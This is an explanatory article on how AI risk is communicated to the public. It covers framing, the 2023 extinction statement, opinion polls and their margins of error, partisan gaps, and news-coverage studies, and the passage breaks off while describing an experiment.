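# Communicating AI risk to the general public: framing, media coverage and political backlash

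## What communicating AI risk involves

Communicating AI risk means telling people who do not work on artificial intelligence what could go wrong with it, how good the evidence is, and what companies and governments could do about it. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and the companies that build the systems all do this, mostly for people who follow the subject only occasionally. Much of the relevant theory comes from older research on health, science and political communication. Most of the evidence specific to AI is American, which especially limits how far findings about political parties apply elsewhere, since few other countries have only two main parties.

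Clear writing is a smaller part of communicating AI risk than it seems. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, rejects the "deficit model". This is the belief that people who resist a scientific claim simply lack information. Audiences may understand what scientists know and still disagree, because they also weigh their own goals, values and beliefs. For example, a reader can understand how a chatbot might help a criminal and still oppose a law to prevent it because they distrust the government that would enforce it.

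### The risks and the people who describe them

Public discussion of AI risk is mainly about immediate harms, misuse and loss of control. Immediate harms are those AI already causes, such as bias, fraud, job loss or harm to children. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for instance to break into computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The most severe outcomes, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, are called existential risks.

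The categories overlap. A scammer who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's account is misusing AI and doing immediate harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the field differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from invented facts to loss of control. Systemic risks arise when a whole society adopts the technology, and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. The report leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on the most capable systems. Newspaper readers could easily take "AI safety" to cover more or less than this, so writers do well to name the risk they mean.

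The evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers have solid data on some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This difference contributes to a long-running dispute. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes two competing narratives, one about future catastrophe and one about present harm. Critics who stress present harm object that talk of extinction is speculative, draws attention away from demonstrated harms and suits the interests of technology companies. Both sets of risks can be real, but people who stress one often argue as if it ruled out the other.

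A warning sounds different depending on who gives it. The companies that train the most capable models know the most about their own systems and also sell them. Academic researchers have less access and usually less to sell, though some hold posts or shares in industry. Campaigners want a particular change, and politicians want to win votes as well as pass laws. Journalists depend on all of these people for material and decide which of them the public hears. One person can also speak in several capacities. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the international report, which makes no specific policy recommendations, and also signed the best-known public warning about AI.

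### The statement of May 2023

AI risk became general news when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and business leaders signed it. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. Two months earlier, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development.

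The organisers wanted to make the most severe AI risks a respectable subject. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it can be difficult to voice concern about these risks and that they hoped to "open up discussion". *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the online forum LessWrong, expressed the same hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of views people can hold in public without seeming eccentric.

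The one-sentence statement does not explain how AI might kill everyone or propose any law, which presumably made it easier for hundreds of people with different views on both points to sign. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation in the press release, but the widely reported statement includes none of them. Suspicion appeared in the first coverage, when the Los Angeles Times ran *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) under a headline that raised the possibility of a marketing ploy.

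### Informing, persuading and mobilising

A communicator may want people to understand a risk, change their opinion about it, or do something. People who give advice on "good communication" often don't state which of these goals they have in mind, and this leads to much bad advice.

Informing people about a risk means leaving the decision to them. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies the communication of evidence, describes this as letting decision-makers make up their own minds, "informed by the evidence, not persuaded by the communicator". Communication of this kind succeeds when readers can explain what the risk is, how strong the evidence is and why some experts doubt it. A rise in concern does not measure success, because a reader may learn a great deal from an article and finish it less worried than before.

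Persuasion succeeds when opinions move in the direction the communicator chose. The statement of May 2023 was an attempt at persuasion, since its signatories wanted governments and the public to rank a risk higher than they did. Mobilisation also requires people to act, for example by writing to a legislator, donating, voting or marching. The sociologist Bert Klandermans called the two tasks consensus mobilisation and action mobilisation. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on social movements, illustrates the difference with the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles in the 1980s, when about 74 per cent of a sample opposed the missiles but 4 per cent took part in a large demonstration against them. Better arguments about the missiles would not have given sympathisers what they needed to turn out, which was contact with the movement, a belief that marching would achieve something, acquaintances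 who were going, and no illness or work shift to stop them.

The three aims call for different texts. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) examines the conflict between the first two in the COVID-19 pandemic. It argues that a slogan such as "masks save lives" is meant to get people to wear masks and gives them no way to judge whether masks work. An informative text would set out the benefits, drawbacks and uncertainties, and might therefore persuade fewer people to wear a mask. But if officials play down the uncertainty about a vaccine's side effects to persuade people to take it, and doctors later find some, people may refuse the next vaccine.

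Mobilising people can conflict even more sharply with informing them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is a strategy paper that aims to get sections of the public to demand AI regulation. It recommends vivid stories of present harm, including news reports that link young people's suicides to chatbots, partly because people judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. It acknowledges that such stories can make the outcome seem more common than it is, but treats them as useful for putting AI on the political agenda however common the outcome may be. This is a sensible use of psychology for an organiser, but it would be a fault in a reporter or a public agency, because readers would come away with a wrong estimate of the danger. Conversely, a careful survey of the evidence that suggests no action would work poorly as a campaign leaflet.

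Researchers disagree about whether persuasion is legitimate at all in risk communication. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* argues on philosophical grounds that public health messages about risk should inform, because a message that steers people while appearing neutral breaks the norms of communication and threatens trust. Oxman and colleagues are more permissive. They think persuasion is easier to justify when the risk is greater and when one person's conduct endangers others more, and harder to justify when there is more uncertainty. They also ask persuaders to make their reasons public and not distort the evidence.

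The Oxman tests conflict when applied to existential risk from AI, since the potential harm to others could hardly be larger but experts disagree profoundly about how likely it is. The analogy with masks is also loose, because a reader can wear a mask but can do little about a powerful AI system except through politics, where the merits of each remedy are in doubt. The safest reading of the tests is that a writer has more justification for urging people to take the question seriously than for urging them to support a particular law.

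The list of three is not exhaustive. The National Academies identify five goals for science communication. One is to engage with different groups so that their concerns help shape the solution, which a company or ministry cannot do if it only puts out information.

### Frames

No text can include everything, so every writer chooses which aspects of an issue to stress. This choice is called a frame. In the standard account, by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, uses the Cold War as an example. American news reports of that period presented a distant civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

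Suppose that a legislature is considering a bill under which the developers of the largest AI models must publish a safety plan. A reporter could write:

- "The bill would make the companies behind the most powerful AI systems show the public how they plan to prevent a disaster."
- "The bill would make American AI companies publish new safety paperwork that their foreign rivals can skip."

Both sentences could be true of the same bill. In the first, the problem is a possible disaster, the companies are responsible, and the remedy is disclosure. In the second, the problem is the burden of disclosure, the legislature is responsible, and the natural remedy is to drop the bill or wait for other countries. Neither sentence contains an explicit argument. Much of their effect comes from what they leave out, and Entman held that omissions may guide an audience as much as the words do. The extinction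 statement defines a problem and says how important it is, but it names no cause, and its only remedy is to give the problem priority.

These are emphasis frames, which each bring forward a different consideration that might reasonably bear on the reader's opinion. Psychologists also study the narrower effect of choosing between logically equivalent wordings. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, gives the example of an economic programme that can be described as leaving 95 per cent of people employed or 5 per cent unemployed. Similarly, a chatbot can be described as getting 90 questions in 100 right or 10 in 100 wrong. If someone approves of the chatbot under one description and disapproves under the other, their opinion depends on an arbitrary choice of wording.

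When a statistic can be worded in two equivalent ways, a writer can largely solve the problem by printing both figures. Emphasis can't be solved this way, because even a text that mentioned every consideration would have to put one of them first. Emphasis is also the more common problem. De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that emphasis frames are closer to real journalism, and that switching between equivalent figures is a poor model of a political argument.

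How worrying framing effects are depends on how readers use frames. Entman feared that if elites can produce different majorities by framing an issue differently, it becomes hard to say what the public's true opinion is. Druckman accepted that some people judge incompetently but concluded that citizens on the whole use frames in a reasoned way, as information about what matters. In his view, a communicator who frames an AI law as a matter of public safety gives readers a reason that they can consider and reject.

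### Salience, party cues and polarisation

Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, as distinct from what they think about it. (Entman used the word differently, for the prominence of a piece of information within a text.) A voter may favour strict rules for AI and still choose between candidates on prices, crime or health care. American opinion on AI looks much like this, with broad support for regulation but a low rank for the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. Campaigners therefore try to raise salience even where most people already agree with them.

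A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which people use as a shortcut to their own opinion. For example, if a report describes a bill on AI as "a Republican senator's bill" and not just "a senator's bill", readers can infer whether people like them probably support it. Nobody can study every bill, and some scholars consider using such shortcuts effectively to be part of being a competent citizen. But cues pose a problem for communicators because readers may make up their minds before they reach the evidence, and a writer can give a cue unintentionally by naming a politician or using a phrase that one side favours.

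Polarisation is a widening gap between the views of different parties' supporters, so people can disagree about a policy without being polarised. Suppose two parties are of equal size and 60 per cent of each party's supporters favour an AI law. People disagree about the law, but not along party lines. If support then rises to 80 per cent in one party and falls to 40 per cent in the other, the law has become a partisan issue, with a 40-point gap between the parties. A campaign that tracks only national support would miss this change, because the national figure is still 60 per cent.

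Raising public concern about an issue can also polarise it. Politicians have little reason to take sides on an issue that few voters care about. When more voters start to care, politicians have a reason to take positions, and their supporters may begin to follow them and divide along party lines. This is not inevitable, but making AI a bigger issue also makes it more attractive to parties looking for one to campaign on.

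### Two kinds of backlash

"AI backlash" can refer to backlash against the technology or against warnings about it. The first is public resistance to building or using AI, as when residents fight a data centre or employees refuse to work with a new system. The second is organised or partisan rejection of the people who warn of a risk and of the rules they propose. Criticism alone does not amount to the second kind. The journalists who wondered in 2023 whether the extinction statement was marketing were doing their job, as are the scholars who think it a distraction. The super PACs that Trippenbach and colleagues describe come much closer, because their founders set them up to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

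Communicating AI risk can provoke a backlash against the technology or against the communicator. If a frightening message does not distinguish between uses of AI and offers no remedy except refusal, readers may turn against the technology as a whole, including a diagnostic tool that would have helped them. Other readers may turn against the writer because they notice an exaggeration, remember a predicted disaster that did not happen on time, recognise the vocabulary of a political party they oppose, or work in an industry that the proposed rules would cost money. A calmer text lowers these risks but does not remove them, because people with a stake in the outcome will organise against an effective warning however carefully it is worded.

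Whether public resistance to AI counts as damage depends on the communicator's aim. For a campaigner who wants to halt AI development, resistance is the goal. A health service trying to introduce a reliable AI tool would consider the same resistance a failure. A reporter has no reason to want or fear it, provided that readers have understood the risk correctly. Backlash against the warnings themselves is harder for anyone to welcome, because it can lead people to dismiss accurate information as well as advocacy.

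## Finding out what readers already think

Opinion polls are the easiest way to learn what readers already think. Recent US polls consistently show that more people worry about AI than look forward to it, and that large majorities want rules for it, though few treat it as an issue that decides their vote. The percentages can shift by 20 points or more with the wording of the question, so a writer who quotes a figure without that wording may misinform readers about public opinion.

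### Who answered

Some pollsters choose people at random, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Others use opt-in panels, which anyone can join online. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for the website Our World in Data. It leaves out opt-in polls because they can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

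Polls also conflict on whether younger people are more worried about AI than older people. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), concern about AI rises with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Surveys with random recruitment show the opposite pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, against 30 per cent of those over 64.

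The opt-in panel is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the question may matter too. Fox News drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file in May 2026. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 66 per cent of those under 30 put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Young people may expect more harm from AI and still be less drawn to regulation, or the samples may differ. Someone writing for students would be unwise to rely on one poll.

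### Worry about AI in general

All five surveys that Roser compared had more negative answers than positive ones, but the sizes of the two groups varied widely, as the newest figures from four of the pollsters show. The Pew figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and the Quinnipiac figures from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll by a university in Connecticut.

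| Poll (2026) | Adults | What people judged | Middle answer? | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Growing use of AI in daily life | Yes | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or good | Yes | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over ten years | Yes | 39% | 18% |
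| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September | 1,202 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | No | 53% | 34% |

Much of the variation probably comes from whether the poll offered a middle answer. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did. Quinnipiac offered only more harm or more good, which pushed people with mixed feelings to choose a side. A journalist who compared Pew's 9 per cent with Quinnipiac's 34 per cent could wrongly report that AI's popularity had almost quadrupled over the summer.

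The option to say "not sure" has a similar effect. A Pew researcher told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions. Without it, many of those people give an opinion they may have formed seconds earlier. The researcher also said Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" because the public does not use them, which is a good rule for articles too.

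People also judge AI's effect on the country more harshly than its effect on themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports a February survey in which 40 per cent expected a negative effect on society and 16 per cent a positive one, compared with 31 and 23 per cent for their own lives. Opinions differ even more by subject. Annenberg found that 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to help medical research and 16 per cent expected it to do harm, whereas for personal privacy 6 per cent expected a good effect and 69 per cent a bad one. Someone who is negative about AI in a general poll may therefore be enthusiastic about an AI system that finds new drugs.

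Trends also need careful reading. Pew has asked about concern and excitement every year since 2021, when 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. Almost all of the rise since then came between 2022 and 2023, when the share went from 38 to 52 per cent, according to *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. "Concern has risen sharply since 2021" is true, but it suggests that concern is still rising. Concern kept rising after 2023 only among people under 30, reaching 55 per cent in 2026.

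### How many people fear extinction

Headline writers are especially drawn to the share of people who think AI might kill everyone. In September 2026, 73 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at only one in a hundred could honestly say they are concerned.

Less than two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults online, on behalf of Politico, how great a risk AI posed to humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 37 per cent at least a significant one. The magazine The Argument set a higher bar when it asked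 3,008 registered voters, between 29 May and 3 June, whether extinction because of AI was likely. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said it was.

These results are compatible, since people can be concerned about something they think is improbable. But none of them supports the claim that "three-quarters of Americans think AI will wipe us out." An accurate sentence would show readers what each number means: "In a September poll, 73 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival; in another poll a few months earlier, 27 per cent thought extinction likely."

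When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Extinction by runaway machines is therefore not the public's main fear.

### Support for rules, and how wording moves it

Most Americans support regulating AI under almost any wording of the question. In Annenberg's survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 68 per cent in June and July. Fox News found that 80 per cent of voters would put protecting the public first when writing AI rules and 19 per cent would put innovation first. Quinnipiac included a drawback in its question, and 86 per cent still wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

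The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 78 to 59 per cent. The institute presents this as evidence that support survives a change of framing. That is fair for the direction of opinion, since oversight won every time by at least five to two. However, the questions differed in the policies they described as well as in their wording, and the items with the most and least support in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) show how much changed between them.

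The 78 per cent came from a choice between mandatory safety measures and no regulation. The first option mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. The second made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Neither mentioned any drawback of regulation, although the institute's report says that most policy items paired each option with its strongest objection. The 59 per cent came from a question about government experts testing advanced models for national security risks. The question included critics' fears of too much government influence over private companies and slower American development. The lower support could come from the critics' argument, the narrower policy or distrust of government experts, and the survey can't separate their effects.

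The same survey includes a cleaner comparison, in which the description of a temporary ban on building more powerful AI stayed the same but the alternative changed. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, compared with 21 per cent when it was mandatory safeguards. Campaigners for and against a ban could each quote an accurate figure that seems to support them. The institute's explanation, that people were mainly refusing to leave AI unregulated, fits both results better than the idea that most voters want development to stop.

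In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). People who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily want to halt it. When Quinnipiac offered more options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down.

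A campaigning organisation that wants regulation chooses which poll questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. The results may still be accurate, and the institute deserves credit for publishing every question. Writers who use such a poll should state the organisation's aim and, if possible, include a figure from a pollster with no stake in the issue.

### Is a five-point gap between the parties real?

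In the institute's survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", including 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans. A writer needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce before reporting that Democrats are keener on an off switch.

The institute puts its full-sample margin of error at 4.2 points, but that applies to the whole sample and not to a difference between two parts of it. About 35 per cent of the 1,007 respondents were Democrats, or roughly 352 people, and the report gives about 339 Republicans. For two random samples, the usual 95 per cent margin on a gap is

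1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. Here that gives 1.96 × √[(0.88 × 0.12)/352 + (0.83 × 0.17)/339], or about 5.2 points. The gap is 5 points, so the plausible range runs from about zero to 10.

Pollsters also count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population, and this weighting widens the range further. A simple random sample of 1,007 would have a margin of 3.1 points, whereas the institute reports 4.2, about 1.36 times as large. If weighting affects the party groups equally, the margin on the gap grows to about 7 points. The true gap could then be anything from 12 points, with Democrats keener, to 2 points the other way. Even this range holds only if people on an opt-in panel behave like a random sample.

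The institute calls partisan differences on its main safety items "negligible", but a survey of this size could easily miss a real gap of 8 or 10 points. The survey does support the claim that large majorities of both parties agreed with the statement. But the statement was easy to agree with, because it named no mechanism, cost or counterargument, and people tend to agree when answering agree-or-disagree questions.

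When a pollster publishes a margin of error for each party, a quick way to get the margin on the gap between them is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root. In a July 2026 poll of 1,165 adults on other subjects, AP-NORC (2026) gave margins of 6.0 points for 379 Republicans and 5.4 for 530 Democrats, so the margin on the gap between them is about 8 points. In an ordinary national poll of this size, a party gap smaller than that is rarely worth a headline.

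### Agreement on rules and signs of a party gap

Some partisan gaps on AI are much too large to be noise. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Given the survey's sample size and weighting, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 7 points. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A journalist could use the Annenberg survey to write a headline about either bipartisan support for regulation or a partisan divide, so a fair article would give both parties' figures.

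Republicans and Democrats have moved in opposite directions on Pew's yearly question. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 59 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2023, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. In June 2026, according to Roser, they were 49 and 56 per cent. The national share, however, was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026. The latest gap between the parties is modest but, given Pew's larger sample, probably real.

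The change is clearer in attitudes to the companies. In the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which joined the ranking only in 2026 and had been in a public dispute with the Trump administration, had a gap of 1 point. The survey rates firms, not policies, and people may be reacting to the firms' politics more than to their technology.

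A partisan gap has also begun to appear over jobs. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of American workers to compare Democrats' and Republicans' use of AI and their fear of losing work to it. Democrats used AI at work more often, but the difference became statistically insignificant once the researchers allowed for education. They detected no difference between the parties in fear of job loss through 2025, but by early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 points that education and occupation did not explain. Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reported a much wider gap at about the same time, with 50 per cent of employed Democrats and 32 per cent of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Annenberg did not adjust its figures for occupation, which may account for part of the difference.

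Despite these differences, AI is not a settled party issue. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, the gap between the parties was narrowest on AI regulation. It was still 65 points, but naming two politicians in the question is a party cue. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Many readers have a view on AI that they don't yet connect to a party, though the gaps on pace, companies and jobs suggest that this may change.

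### Worried but not voting on it

A poll about AI makes people think about AI, so it is a poor measure of the issue's salience. A Fox News poll found that 77 per cent of voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but people can call a dozen issues urgent when asked about each one separately. When they rank issues, they have to choose between them. Mint reported in a mid-2026 editorial that Americans ranked AI 29th out of 39 election issues, but it did not name the poll, so the ranking is best treated as a rough indication.

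The Argument's poll gives firmer evidence, because it put both questions to the same voters. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That means only about one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely did put it there, a share barely higher than among other voters.

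Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which goes further than the evidence. They may rank AI third, think the danger is distant or see no candidate who would do anything about it. A truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC story expected self-driving trucks to take his job and said he could do nothing to control it. Another alarming statistic is unlikely to make the issue more pressing for people like him, but an explanation of who decides and when might.

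These rankings may already be out of date because they predate the warnings about uncontrolled AI agents in September 2026 and the November midterm elections, in which data centres became an issue in several major races. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 per cent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this does not show that they would base their own votes on it.

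### Readers in other countries

American polls are a poor guide to readers elsewhere. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 per cent of Americans see AI's present effect on society as negative, 10 per cent see it as positive, and most call it mixed, which makes the United States one of the more pessimistic countries surveyed. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise reports less concern in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Familiarity does not seem to reassure people. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". An article that opens by acknowledging readers' fears may suit Americans but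 puzzle readers in a country where most people look forward to the technology.

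## How the news media cover AI risk

Most adults never take a course on AI, so they learn much of what they know about it from the news. Researchers study this coverage through content analysis, which means collecting a large set of articles, sorting them into categories and counting how many fall into each. The largest recent studies suggest that most articles about AI report no harm. Those that do are mostly about jobs, deception, misuse and discrimination, and few mention human extinction.

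### Which risks appear

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise the harms each article reported and sort them by type. The model identified at least one harm in 16,312 articles, or 38 per cent.

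Half of those 16,312 articles mentioned a risk to society, usually economic damage or the use of AI to deceive people. A third mentioned a legal or rights problem such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental damage in 1.9 per cent. Slightly under 3 per cent of all the AI articles in the sample mentioned existential risk.

The figures for rarer risks are rough. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand, and the model's sorting matched theirs with an overall score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The team therefore reported only the six categories in which the model identified at least 70 per cent of the harms the two researchers had put there. Even in some of those, the researchers had put more than a third of the model's selections in other categories.

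*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, used a different set of seven categories and found a much closer match, of 0.90. It covered 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. Among American articles that reported a harm, 37 per cent mentioned socioeconomic or environmental damage, 31 per cent malicious use, and 20 per cent the safety failures and limitations of AI systems. This last category includes articles about chatbots with weak safeguards as well as articles about runaway AI. The least covered category across the six countries, at 9 per cent, was people's over-reliance on AI and loss of independence.

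Both studies miss a lot of journalism. The six-country researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they identified, because the rest had disappeared or was behind a paywall or sign-up page. Both samples also end in October 2024, before data centres became a prominent issue in American elections, so the environmental share is probably higher now.

Article counts also don't measure prominence. A paragraph deep in a business story counts as much as the June 2023 cover of Time, which read "The End of Humanity" (Freethink, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*). People may remember existential risk even if it is rarely in the news, though Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments suggest that it does not displace concern about immediate harms.

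### Tone, and differences between left and right

News coverage of AI used to be mostly favourable. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an analysis of the New York Times in which optimistic coverage consistently outweighed pessimistic coverage. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) summarises two studies that show coverage becoming more mixed. Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of the New York Times and found growing concern about loss of control, ethics and jobs, alongside growing optimism about health care and education. Ouchchy and colleagues found that reporting on AI ethics moved from enthusiasm in 2014 to a more critical and balanced tone by 2018.

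There is less evidence on the tone of current coverage. *Perceptions of AI*, by CARMA, a company that sells media analysis, draws on 6,006 articles in 45 markets and describes headlines as still dominated by innovation and productivity. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes American news media as increasingly wary of AI because of stories about real harms. Both could be right, since the same newspaper can celebrate a product launch and investigate a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

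The best-known comparison of liberal and conservative news coverage of AI is *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere (2023), which covers 7,840 articles. According to PsyPost (2023), the researchers used software that measures the balance of positive and negative emotional words. Liberal outlets such as the New York Times and the Guardian were more negative about AI than conservative ones such as the Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail. The researchers linked the difference to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI would magnify social biases.

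Word counts are a crude measure, because an article about AI that detects cancer will contain many grim words. The choice of outlets also matters. The Wall Street Journal is both a conservative newspaper and a business newspaper, and a Dutch study cited by Allaham and colleagues found business newspapers more favourable to AI than general ones.

The American part of the six-country study suggests that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets now differ more in which harms they report than in whether they report harm. Allaham and colleagues took each outlet's leaning from the ratings website Media Bias Fact Check. The table gives the percentage of articles reporting harm that mentioned each risk, and an article could mention several.

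| Risk | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Most of these articles came from more moderate outlets, with only about 970 from left-leaning outlets and 460 from right-leaning ones. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points. The differences on socioeconomic harm and discrimination are well above that, but the difference on malicious use is only slightly above it.

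Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but meant something different by it. Their examples included Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour and chatbots that favour the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of colour and on a wrongful arrest after a faulty facial recognition match. Readers of both could therefore agree that "AI is biased" while having opposite biases in mind.

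When covering safety failures, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets focused on weak safeguards. The 27-country study also found existential risk slightly more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones). Extinction was therefore not a mainly left-wing worry in the press, at least up to late 2024.

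Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, analysed how Fox News has discussed AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. She found that the outlet mainly presents the risk as a Chinese threat, as ideological overreach by the left and as a matter of individual responsibility. Company negligence, the usual target of proposed safety laws, is not among these main framings.

The British pattern has been less stable. Allaham and colleagues cite 2018 research in which right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins found no evidence of strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023. Headlines are a small part of an article, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

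### Whether coverage changes opinion

Content analysis cannot show how articles affect readers. People choose their newspapers, so a Guardian reader who worries about algorithmic bias may have worried about it before reading its coverage. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning articles to readers at random.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) first analysed American coverage of AI and the signals that elites give the public about it. They then ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The messages dealt with racial bias in automated decisions, automation in the labour market or the social effects of large language models, all prominent in the previous year's news. Mitts and Raviv randomly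 varied what the message said and who delivered it. They measured support for regulating AI with attitude questions and "quasi-behavioural" measures, which typically ask people to take some small action.

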